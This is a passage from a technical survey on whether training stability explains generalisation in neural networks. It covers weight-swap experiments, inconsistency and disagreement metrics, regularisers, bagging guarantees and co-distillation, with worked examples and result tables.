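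A certificate can therefore be smaller because the verifier lost less precision, even if the procedure generalises no better. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker warn that optimising the certificate is guaranteed to improve only the upper bound on the gap. On the tweets, for example, tighter clipping gave tighter bounds. At their smallest limit, γ = 0.01, no weight can move by more than 0.05 in 100 steps. This narrows the intervals and makes the procedure more stable, but also limits how much the network can learn, so a smaller bound on the gap could come with a higher test loss.

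## Does measured stability predict the generalisation gap?

Measured stability could be useful even without a certificate if procedures that appear more stable also have smaller generalisation gaps. In many experiments they do. But the learning rate, the length of training and errors in the labels can each affect both stability and the gap, so the correlation does not by itself show that stability keeps the gap small.

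### Swapping one training example

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory with pairs of training runs. They set aside one random training example, then made a second training set by putting it in place of another random example. They trained on both sets with the same seed and recorded the distance between the two networks' weights, layer by layer, every 100 steps. They did this with small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with AlexNet on ImageNet, and with a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank, a text collection with 929,000 training words. They report four findings:

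1. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10.
2. The distance between the weights grew more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps, even where the proof allows exponential growth.
3. The distance and the gap often rose together.
4. The two runs separated faster if SGD met the swapped example at the very first step. This effect was strongest on ImageNet.

The second and fourth findings show that the proof's bound is pessimistic and that the burn-in period the proof relies on is real. Only the third finding concerns prediction, and it is weak evidence. Both quantities start near zero and usually grow during training, so they would correlate within a run even if neither affected the other.

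The first finding compares different runs, but a network trained with a smaller step size has also learned less by any given epoch, and a network that has barely trained has almost no gap. A comparison on MNIST is more useful because replacing cross-entropy with a squared loss somewhat reduced both the gap and the distance between the weights without slowing training.

### Many procedures, several subsets and seeds

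Johnson and Zhang compared many training procedures, using four disjoint subsets with eight seeds each (four seeds on ImageNet). They first varied only the learning rate, which was constant within each run, and the length of training, from 25 to 2,000 epochs on CIFAR.

The results depended on how noisy the end of training was. In one set of experiments, the final network was a running average of the weights over recent steps, which reduces this noise. In these experiments, the sum of inconsistency and output instability tracked the generalisation gap across all learning rates. On CIFAR, the gap sometimes rose and then fell as training continued, and the sum did the same, so they did not match merely because both grew with time.

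Without the running average, the sum tracked the gap only among procedures with the same learning rate. At a constant learning rate, the last few batches keep moving the weights, and a larger learning rate moves them further. This extra movement raised inconsistency without a matching rise in the gap, just as adding noise to the average of ten numbers does. Output instability, which averages over seeds, hardly changed.

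Johnson and Zhang concluded that the sum predicts the gap when the noise at the end of training is equally low in all the procedures. Either a running average or a learning rate that shrinks to zero achieves this. They then tested procedures that met this condition. On CIFAR-10, the procedures also differed in architecture, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The correlation held on all three datasets.

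Inconsistency alone predicted the gap almost as well as the sum did, but sensitivity to the data may still matter. When the final noise was low, inconsistency and output instability each tracked the gap, so the experiment does not show which matters more.

### When the settings drive both quantities

Kendall's rank correlation is the simplest score for such a comparison. It is the share of pairs of procedures that rank in the same order on both quantities, minus the share that rank in opposite orders. A value of 0.84 means that the procedure with the larger sum also had the larger gap in 92 per cent of pairs.

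A high score could arise just because a certain learning rate, for example, raises both inconsistency and the gap. Johnson and Zhang therefore added two stricter scores from earlier work. The first is the rank correlation among procedures that differ in only one setting, averaged over the settings. The second measures how much knowing which of two procedures has the higher inconsistency helps to predict which has the larger gap, when up to two of the settings are already known. It uses the choice of known settings that gives the lowest score, and ranges from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction).

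| Score | Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all pairs | Sum | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| | Inconsistency alone | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation, one setting varied | Sum | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| | Inconsistency alone | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Information, up to two settings known | Sum | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| | Inconsistency alone | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

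An information score of 0.38 corresponds to the two rankings agreeing on about 85 per cent of pairs. In a similar analysis of single networks, a ranking based on rules of thumb, such as preferring small batches and data augmentation, scored at most 0.02. The link is therefore not just a by-product of comparing different architectures, for instance.

These scores still cannot show whether inconsistency causes the generalisation gap. If two procedures differ only in training length, the longer run may have more inconsistency and a larger gap because it fits the training data more closely. Testing whether inconsistency itself matters requires changing it directly while keeping the other settings fixed.

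Confidence could also be a common cause of inconsistency and the generalisation gap. Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a cat, one giving "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The KL divergence between their predictions is 1.76, and the wrong network's cross-entropy loss is 2.30. If the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence rises to 4.50 and the loss to 4.61, although neither network has changed its answer. Johnson and Zhang measured the gap in cross-entropy, so overconfidence on new images would raise both inconsistency and the gap. It cannot be the whole explanation, because inconsistency also rose with the gap in error rates, with rank correlations of 0.60 on CIFAR-10, 0.74 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.9 on ImageNet.

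Inconsistency predicted test error much less well than it predicted the generalisation gap. Its rank correlation with test error was 0.49 on CIFAR-10, 0.36 on CIFAR-100 and −0.10 on ImageNet. In one series of ImageNet runs, longer training widened the gap but lowered the test error over most of the range. Choosing the most consistent of those networks would have selected an undertrained one.

### Label noise and delayed generalisation

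*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) measured stability on CIFAR-10 after corrupting the training labels with probabilities from 0 to 50 per cent. The weights never settled because the learning rate was constant, so the paper averaged the test loss over 1,200 epochs and estimated how much that average changed when one training example was changed. For VGG16, an image classifier, both the estimated change and the test error grew with the share of wrong labels.

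By contrast, ResNet-18's generalisation gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and smaller at 50 per cent, where the network fitted its training labels poorly, so its training error was high as well as its test error. If VGG16 follows the same pattern, its gap shrank between 25 and 50 per cent noise while its stability got worse. This is a guess, because the paper reports stability estimates and gaps for different networks.

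For ResNet-18, Chandramoorthy and colleagues found that the autocorrelation of the test loss also put the five noise levels in the same order as the gap. This autocorrelation measures how strongly the loss at one time predicts the loss later in the run. But computing it requires labelled test data, which can be used to measure the gap directly.

Pranjić, Roth and Tutschku (2026), in *Grokking and epoch-wise double descent in quantum neural networks*, tracked stability during a training run in which the test error fell long after the model had fitted its training data. The model was a simulated two-qubit quantum circuit with 45 adjustable parameters, trained to separate two rings of points. It fitted the 100 training points by epoch 184, but its test error stayed near 0.3 until epoch 3,418 and dropped below 0.1 only at epoch 5,477. To measure stability, they retrained the model with single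 points left out and recorded how much the loss changed. That change fell sharply in the same period as the test error.

Here, longer training made the model more stable and more accurate, so instability and test error do not always grow with training time. However, this is one run of a tiny model, and the test points were not a fresh sample from the training distribution. Pranjić and colleagues placed them close to the ideal boundary between the classes, where a small shift in the learned boundary changes many predictions. This makes the test error unusually sensitive to the shifts that the stability measure detects.

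### Comparison with sharpness

Before Johnson and Zhang's work, a large comparison of possible predictors had found that measures of sharpness, or how quickly the training loss rises around the trained weights, best predicted the generalisation gap. Johnson and Zhang compared inconsistency with two such measures in ten cases, which included image classifiers, either trained from scratch or fine-tuned, and two text tasks. Each case had a fixed dataset, architecture and basic settings, and only the training objective varied. Networks were trained with a penalty that encourages consistent predictions, an objective that favours flat regions of the loss, both, or neither.

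They rescaled every quantity to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then they left out one network at a time, fitted a straight line to the others and used it to predict the omitted network's gap. The score is the average prediction error, so lower is better, and a score near 1 is very poor.

| Predictor | Data used | Range over the ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Held-out inputs without labels | 0.09–0.27 |
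| Rise in loss after a small harmful change to the weights | Training data | 0.21–0.98 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | Training data | 0.50–1.00 |
| Rise in loss after a small harmful change to the weights | Held-out data with labels | 0.14–0.72 |
| Largest curvature of the loss | Held-out data with labels | 0.13–0.91 |

When the sharpness measures used only training data, inconsistency beat both of them in all ten cases, though it had the advantage of extra unlabelled data. When Johnson and Zhang gave the sharpness measures labelled held-out data, inconsistency still did best in eight cases. Inconsistency also needs more computation, because it requires several networks trained in the same way, whereas sharpness can be measured on one.

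The samples are small. The ten cases include 208 networks in total, with 16 to 24 per case, but each case has only four to six training procedures, with four networks from each. Networks from the same procedure often had nearly the same gap, so each line is based on only a few distinct comparisons.

About half of the training procedures penalised inconsistency, so a predictor could score well in this experiment mainly by detecting which networks had that penalty. Sharpness could have scored well in a similar way, since other procedures reduced it and also reduced the gap. But in several cases the networks trained for consistency had even smaller gaps while remaining sharper. A flat loss is therefore not necessary for a small gap, although the experiment provides less evidence about how well inconsistency predicts the gap among networks trained without any such penalty.

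### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

If two networks each misclassify 34 per cent of new images, they could disagree on between 0 and 68 per cent of them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate samples and found that their disagreement rate was close to their test error. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the two rates are close even when both networks train on the same data and differ only in the random seed. For networks with no training errors, the gap between training and test error equals the test error, so disagreement estimates both.

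The table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks per row, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

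Changing the whole training set produces only about five points more disagreement than changing the seed. Disagreement between single networks is therefore a poor measure of how much the data matter, because most of it would occur if only the seed changed.

Jiang and colleagues also varied settings such as width, depth and batch size. Disagreement usually explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in test error. The figure was that high partly because they mixed networks trained with and without data augmentation. Within either group, it was around 70 per cent.

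### Why the two rates match

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the *calibration* of the combined predictions of many networks trained with different seeds. Calibration means that, for example, among all the images that 70 per cent of the networks classify as cats, 70 per cent are cats.

If 70% of networks label each image in a group "cat" and the rest say "dog", two random networks disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If 70% of the images are also cats and the rest are dogs, a random network is wrong with the same probability, because it can call a cat a dog (0.7 × 0.3) or a dog a cat (0.3 × 0.7). The true label therefore behaves like the prediction of one more network. The same argument works for any other percentage and, with more algebra, for more than two classes.

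If only 60 per cent of the images in the group are cats, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, while the disagreement is still 0.42. In general, error and disagreement differ by at most the calibration error, which adds up the mismatches between vote share and actual frequency (here 70 and 60 per cent) over all classes and vote shares. In the table above, that limit is three to four times the actual difference.

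Agreement between classifiers matches their accuracy only on average across images. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 5,000 pairs of classifiers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each, using a kernel method instead of a neural network. Average agreement was within 0.8 percentage points of average accuracy, but the two often differed on individual images, and these differences happened to cancel.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that the method is circular. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, but checking that the vote is calibrated on the new data requires them, and anyone who has the labels can calculate the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data come from the training distribution.

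Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more, even on the CIFAR-10 test set. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds images from another source. Test error nevertheless rose almost linearly with disagreement. The link between disagreement and test error therefore seems more robust than the calibration-based explanation for it.

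Some assumption, such as calibration, is needed to infer test error from disagreement between training runs. If every run produces a model that labels all inputs "cat", the models never disagree, but their test error is high and their combined vote is badly calibrated.

There are also real settings where the match fails:

- **Networks that have not fitted their training data.** Johnson and Zhang found near-equality on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Their ImageNet networks had an average training error of about 16 per cent, and disagreement had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with test error.
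- **Some changes of image type.** Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other types. For pre-trained networks, the match was approximate in most combinations but failed from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches and from sketches to photographs.
- **Deliberate manipulation.** *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines error bounds based on how much more two classifiers can disagree on new data than on the original data. On a newer CIFAR-10 test set, attacks on the images raised the true error from 9.3 to 35.7 per cent. The three bounds then gave 15.4, 20.2 and 28.5 per cent, all below the true error.

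### Language models

In two of their ten cases, Johnson and Zhang fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and whether a sentence answers a question. The prediction errors were 0.15 and 0.18 for inconsistency, compared with 0.58 and 0.98 for the first sharpness measure on training data.

In each of these cases, all the fine-tuned networks started from the same pre-trained model, so changing the seed affected only fine-tuning, which may leave out most of the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pre-trained models with 43 randomly chosen seeds and fine-tuned each one ten times with different seeds. The pre-training seed accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance in how well the final models generalised, so varying only the fine-tuning seed would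 have shown only the remaining quarter.

Pre-training also varies with the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this in models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied and 0.0082 when both did. Each figure comes from five runs and could easily be off by a third, but either source alone seems to produce most of the variation, as in the CIFAR-10 table above. If so, fixing only the initial weights would remove little of the seed noise from a comparison between two training sets. These figures measure variation only in the average loss, and two models with the same loss can give different answers.

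Other recent work on language models uses similar words for different properties. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that "circuit stability" predicts several kinds of generalisation, but the term refers to whether one trained model uses the same internal process across different inputs. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) take it as a sign that a language model's answer is wrong when a second model assigns that answer a low probability. They aim to catch individual errors, including confident ones, so they compare two existing models on one answer, without retraining.

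## Do weight decay, dropout and averaging help by stabilising training?

A penalty that makes training more stable can narrow the generalisation gap and still raise the test loss. The averaging example shows both effects exactly. Take ten independent numbers with variance 1 and, this time, a true mean of 1. The procedure picks the w that minimises

(1/10) Σᵢ (zᵢ − w)² + λw².

The solution is w = s·m, where m is the average of the ten numbers and s = 1/(1 + λ), so the penalty shrinks the average towards zero. The expected gap is 0.2s, and the expected test loss is

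1 + 0.1s² + (1 − s)².

The 1 is the variance of a new number, 0.1s² comes from the variation of w between training sets, and (1 − s)² comes from pulling w away from the true mean. The table's last column gives the expected squared difference between the values of w from two fresh samples.

| λ | s | Training loss | Gap | Test loss | Difference between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 1.100 | 0.200 |
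| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.182 | 1.091 | 0.165 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.175 | 0.100 | 1.275 | 0.050 |
| infinite | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0 |

With λ = 0.1, the best value, the gap falls by 0.018, but the training loss rises by 0.009, so the test loss falls by only 0.009. With λ = 1, the gap is half its original size, but the predictions are worse than with no penalty.

For n numbers the best λ is 1/n, which lowers the test loss by 1/(n(n + 1)), or 0.009 for ten numbers and about a millionth for a thousand. If the true mean were 0, the strongest penalty would be best, because it would pull w to the true mean. The benefit of a penalty therefore depends on where it pulls the weights as well as how stable it makes them.

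### What each method changes in the bound

Hardt and colleagues prove lemmas about four common methods, using their comparison of two runs that differ in one example.

- *Weight decay* multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step. For plain SGD this is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss.
- *Gradient clipping* shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit G.
- *Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units at each step. The lemma models this as setting some components of the gradient to zero.
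- *Iterate averaging* returns the average of the weights over all steps instead of the final weights.

| Method | Change in the two-run argument |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | A step on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most 1 + η(β − λ), not 1 + ηβ |
| Gradient clipping | The changed example adds at most 2ηG, not 2ηL |
| Dropout | The changed example adds at most 2sηL on average, where s is the ratio of the shortened gradient's length to the original |
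| Iterate averaging | For convex losses and constant steps, the bound on ε is half as large |

Weight decay could in principle greatly tighten the stability bound. With 50,000 examples, 500,000 steps and βc = 4, the non-convex bound was 0.91, and a decay rate of β/2 would reduce it to 0.19. Practical rates are much smaller. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test error for a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet when ηλ was about 0.005. If ηβ is 2, as at the edge of stability, this lowers the growth factor from 3 to 2.995 per step, which is too small a change to make the bound useful.

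The clipping lemma covers only steps on the changed example. Clipping also alters the steps on shared examples, and when there are several weights, a clipped step can move two runs further apart even if the loss is convex. For dropout, s is the ratio of the gradient's length after dropout to its length before, not the share of components that survive, so zeroing half of a set of equal components shortens the gradient only to about 0.71 of its length. The lemma also leaves out the effect of real dropout on the network's outputs during training, which changes the gradients of the units that stay on.

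Iterate averaging helps because a gradient from late in training affects only the last few sets of weights in the average. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and ten epochs, averaging lowers the convex bound from 0.2 to 0.1.

Dropout and clipping also make the updates smaller, and a smaller step size would tighten the bound in much the same way. All three can make the training loss fall more slowly.

Hardt and colleagues did not check the lemmas experimentally. They switched off every regulariser in the CIFAR-10 runs where they measured the distance between weights. They also trained the language model without dropout to make the results easier to reproduce, and asserted that dropout "would only increase the stability" of their models.

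### Switching regularisers on and off

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same networks with and without the usual regularisers. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Random cropping is a form of data augmentation in which the network trains on a different part of the image each time.

| Network | Neither | Weight decay | Random cropping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75 | 86.03 | 89.31 | 89.05 |
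| Small AlexNet | 76.07 | 77.36 | 79.66 | 81.22 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39 | 53.35 | – | – |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51 | 50.39 | – | – |

Training accuracy was at least 99.8 per cent in every case, so changes in the gap between training and test accuracy come almost entirely from test accuracy. Weight decay changed test accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 points. The smaller differences could be chance, since an accuracy of 86 per cent on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.35 points. Random cropping raised test accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

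The effects were larger on ImageNet.

| Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 59.8% | 39.7 points |
| Weight decay | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 points |
| Data augmentation | 92.3% | 73.0% | 19.4 points |
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.2% | 77.8% | 14.3 points |

Weight decay alone narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy by 16.3 points, with 8.9 coming from lower training accuracy and only 7.4 from higher test accuracy. The averaging example showed the same kind of split. Adding dropout and weight decay to augmentation raised test accuracy by 4.9 points and left training accuracy almost unchanged. The experiment did not vary dropout by itself, so dropout's share of that gain is unknown.

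These regularisers do not make training stable in the worst case. With both dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 per cent of random labels, although its test accuracy was 0.09 per cent. The small AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay. On true labels, it still reached 100 per cent training accuracy with weight decay, and its test accuracy rose by 1.3 points. We would expect this if weight decay suppressed memorisation, but the result comes from one network, and the experiment did not measure how its predictions changed between training sets.

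### How weight decay works in large networks

The final size of the weights cannot explain the benefit of weight decay, contrary to the classical account that it works by keeping the weights small. D'Angelo and colleagues compared runs that started with different learning rates and ended with the same training loss and weight norm. The test errors still differed, and they were lowest in the runs that started with large learning rates.

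They propose a different mechanism for networks that train for many epochs. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing and the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, so the gradients and their random variation shrink toward zero too. Weight decay keeps the loss from approaching zero, so the noise in SGD continues. They conjecture that this noise acts like a penalty on the Jacobian norm, which measures how much the network's outputs change when its weights move slightly. The benefit appears only after the noise is removed, either by lowering the learning rate at the end of training or by taking a running average of the weights, which did slightly better.

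On Tiny-ImageNet, the product ηλ largely determined the results. As ηλ increased, the network's sensitivity, measured by its Jacobian norm, kept falling. The test error fell until ηλ reached about 0.005 and then rose, so lower sensitivity did not always come with lower test error.

This mechanism could involve stability. If swapping a training example moves the weights by a given distance, the outputs change less when the Jacobian norm is smaller. But continued noise also moves the weights more, and D'Angelo and colleagues did not measure how much the weights or predictions differ between training sets.

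Another of their experiments shows that weight decay can help even when there is almost no gap. They trained ResNet-18 on datasets of 10,000 to five million images, repeating the smaller datasets so that the network always saw five million images in total. Weight decay lowered the test error even when the network saw every image only once. It also helped a 124-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The gap was close to zero with or without weight decay, but the final training loss was lower with it.

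For GPT-2, they traced the benefit of weight decay to the *effective* learning rate, η/‖w‖. Smaller weights make each step larger relative to the weights. When they trained without weight decay but adjusted the learning rate to match this ratio, the whole loss curve matched too. The match failed in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, because the runs without weight decay diverged. Weight decay stabilised these runs only in the engineering sense of preventing loss spikes.

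Overfitting returns, however, when a model sees the same text many times. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that removing weight decay severely worsened the validation loss of ordinary next-word predictors trained for 96 epochs on one billion tokens. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used 100 million distinct tokens, raising weight decay above the usual 0.1 lowered the validation loss from 3.88 to 3.42. The best weight decay in *Pre-training under infinite compute* was 30 times the standard value.

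Increasing weight decay can hurt. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that values from 0.1 to 3 could lower or raise the validation loss, and that a value of 10 could do substantial damage. For a model with about a billion parameters trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 worked better than 0.3 or 1.0. In the averaging example, too, the best penalty gets weaker as the data grow. The resemblance is only suggestive, since the effective learning rate could produce the same pattern.

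These experiments varied the regulariser and recorded accuracy or loss. They did not retrain on different data to measure how much the predictions changed, so they cannot show whether regularisers reduce test loss by improving stability. Johnson and Zhang came closest to testing this, because their CIFAR-10 procedures included different amounts of weight decay, but their correlations do not show cause and effect. Penalising the disagreement between networks is a more direct test.

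### Bagging makes any bounded procedure stable

Bagging, Breiman's method of averaging predictors trained on random subsamples, stabilises a procedure without changing how any one network trains. In the original version, each subsample, or *bag*, is a *bootstrap* sample of n examples drawn with replacement. *Subbagging* draws m < n examples without replacement.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a guarantee for any procedure whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, such as the probability of "cat". Let p be the chance that a given example is in a bag. With infinitely many bags, removing a training example changes the prediction by more than ε for at most a share δ of the examples, provided that

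δε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

This holds for every training set and every test point, and the underlying procedure can be as unstable as one likes.

The reason is that a single prediction cannot depend strongly on many independent events at once.

1. Fix a test point, and consider how the prediction varies from bag to bag. If we remove example i, only the bags without it remain. The average prediction then changes by the covariance between the prediction and the presence of example i in the bag, divided by 1 − p.
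2. A prediction between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The presence of one example in a bag is almost independent of the presence of another, and the squared correlations of one quantity with many independent ones add up to at most 1.
3. The squared changes from removing each example in turn therefore add up to at most about p/(4(1 − p)). Dividing by n gives the average squared change, and Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on the share of large changes. (The slight dependence between examples replaces n with n − 1.)

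For n = 50,000, half-size bags and δ = 0.1, the guarantee gives ε ≈ 0.007. For at least 90 per cent of the training photographs, removing that one photograph would change the probability of "cat" by no more than 0.7 percentage points. With bootstrap samples, p is about 0.63 and ε is 0.009. Soloff and colleagues also construct a procedure for which the subbagging guarantee cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

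For a finite ensemble of B networks, the theorem adds √((2/B) ln(4/δ′)) to ε, and adds δ′ to the share of exceptions, to allow for chance differences between the bags. The table uses half-size bags and δ = δ′ = 0.1.

| Networks | Added term | Guaranteed limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.859 | 0.866 |
| 100 | 0.272 | 0.279 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing about the stability of an ensemble of ten networks, which already takes a lot of compute to train. Reducing the added term to 0.007 would take about 150,000 networks. The actual change may be much smaller than the theorem's limit, because the theorem also covers the most erratic procedures.

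Soloff and colleagues simulated subbagging with 10,000 bags, each half the size of the training set. With 500 training points, the instability of a network with 40 hidden units slightly exceeded the theoretical limit without subbagging, and subbagging reduced it. Logistic regression with 200 inputs was highly unstable on 500 points, and subbagging brought it within the limit. With 1,000 points, logistic regression was already about as stable as its subbagged version. The simulations did not measure accuracy.

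### Why the guarantee does not limit the gap

The guarantee fixes the test point and then removes a random training example, which is seldom the one that matters at that point. Suppose we bag the procedure that stores its training photographs and labels all others "cat". With bootstrap samples, about 63 per cent of the networks have stored any given training photograph. This is a majority, so the training error is zero. Every network labels new photographs "cat", so the test error is still 90 per cent. The ensemble meets the guarantee, but the gap between its training and test error is 90 percentage points, the same as without bagging.

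Removing a stored photograph of a truck from the training data changes the ensemble's prediction on that photograph by 63 percentage points. Soloff and colleagues prove that bagging limits the worst-case change to p, the fraction of the data each network trains on, and cannot in general do better. Limiting the change to 0.01 would therefore mean training each network on 1 per cent of the data. The average-case guarantee does support the leave-one-out estimate of the test loss, as hypothesis stability does.

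### Averaging against other changes in the data

In their September 2026 paper, Barber and Samworth extend the guarantee to any kind of random change in the data. Their ensemble averages the procedure's output over random modifications of the training set, which need not be subsets. The bound depends on how well these modifications hide the change in the data. For deleted examples and bagging, it reduces to the earlier result.

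Adding noise to the data protects against corrupted values. Suppose the data are n numbers between −1 and 1, and someone corrupts s of them, chosen at random, without leaving that range. If the ensemble averages over copies of the data with normal noise of standard deviation σ, the mean squared change in its output is at most

s(exp(4s/σ²) − 1) / (4n).

For n = 50,000, one corrupted value and σ = 2, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.003. With ten corrupted values, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. Raising σ to 10 reduces the bound to 0.005, but the noise is then ten times as large as the largest possible value in the data, and a procedure trained on such noisy copies may learn very little.

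Missing data involve a similar trade-off. The ensemble is trained on copies of the data with more values deleted at random, in the pattern in which values tend to go missing. If 1 per cent of the values are typically missing, independently of the data, limiting the mean squared change to 0.05 requires training on copies that lack about 18 per cent of their values.

Barber and Samworth show that a stability bound derived from privacy is far weaker than their own. For half-size bags, the privacy-based bound limits the mean squared change to 0.25 however large n is, while theirs limits it to 0.000005 at n = 50,000. They leave open how much accuracy each form of averaging loses.

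### Networks trained on all the data usually make better ensembles

Averaging the predictions of several networks can lower the test loss for a reason unrelated to sensitivity to data. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probability assigned to the correct class, so the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual networks. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, their average loss is 0.40, while the loss of the averaged prediction, 0.7, is 0.36.

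Averaging helps only if the ensemble members differ, but they don't need different data. A *deep ensemble* trains every network on the full training set and varies only the random seed. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) uses this design because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and deep networks typically do better with more data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, ensembles of independently trained language models approached a lower loss than any single model would reach with more parameters. A student model trained to imitate an ensemble eight times its size kept 83 per cent of the benefit.

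Direct comparisons mostly favour training each network on the full data rather than on a bootstrap sample. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) ran 100 simulations of each of eight regression tasks, and the ordinary bootstrap had 3 to 38 per cent more error on all eight. Bagged ensembles also did worse in every experiment in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), which found that random initial weights and randomness in training already made the networks diverse enough.

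Bootstrapping leaves out about 37 per cent of the distinct training examples, which may explain why it harms deep ensembles but not why it fails to help them. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a second explanation. They gave the training examples random weights, which imitates a fresh sample without leaving any example out, and trained models with several seeds on each reweighted dataset. They split the variation in the predictions into a part due to the data and a part due to the seed. The part due to the seed was larger on all three of their datasets. Seed noise left in the averages would inflate the part due to the data, so the true gap is probably larger. If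 changing the seed already produces most of the variation, resampling the data adds little. However, they measured uncertainty and did not test whether the same split explains test error.

Bagging does not help in the averaging example. With infinitely many half-size bags, the average of the bag averages equals the average of all ten numbers, so the test loss is 1.1 with or without bagging. With ten bags, the loss is 1.11 because the bags are chosen at random. Bagging can improve a procedure only if the procedure's output depends nonlinearly on the data.

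However, *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 bootstrapping could hurt small ensembles but began to help as they grew. A large ensemble averages away more of the extra noise in its members, so the benefit of bootstrapping might not show up in experiments with only a few networks.

Bagging's stability may reduce accuracy when rare examples matter. No example can change the bagged prediction by more than p, so with half-size bags, a photograph that is the only one of its kind can raise the probability of the right class on similar new photographs by at most 0.5. An ensemble trained on all the data has no such limit. Feldman's long-tail argument suggests that a large influence from a single rare example is often useful, but none of these comparisons recorded which test images the bagged ensembles got wrong.

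## Does penalising disagreement between models lower test error?

Penalising disagreement often lowers test error when labelled data are scarce. On the full ImageNet dataset, it did no better than ordinary training with the same computing power. Nearly all of these penalties apply to disagreement between models trained with different random seeds, so we can learn little from them about stability across subsets of the data.

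### How co-distillation works

*Distillation* trains a "student" network to imitate the predictions of a finished "teacher". In *co-distillation*, two networks train at the same time and each is the other's teacher. Johnson and Zhang use this version:

1. Give the two networks different random initial weights, a and b.
2. At each step, draw a separate batch for each network from the same training set.
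3. For each example z = (x, y) in the first network's batch, compute ℓ(a, z) + λ KL(f(b, x) ‖ f(a, x)), and move a to reduce the average. Treat b as fixed.
4. Update b in the same way, with the roles exchanged.

After training, only one of the two networks is needed. Johnson and Zhang set the strength of the penalty, λ, to 1.

If ℓ is cross-entropy, the penalty has the same effect as softening the labels. Apart from a constant, the loss in step 3 is 1 + λ times the cross-entropy against the target

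(y + λ f(b, x)) / (1 + λ),

where y puts all its probability on the labelled class. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "truck", and the partner network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "truck" 0.1. With λ = 1, the target becomes 0.55 for "truck" and 0.45 for "cat", so the network has less to gain from memorising the mistake.

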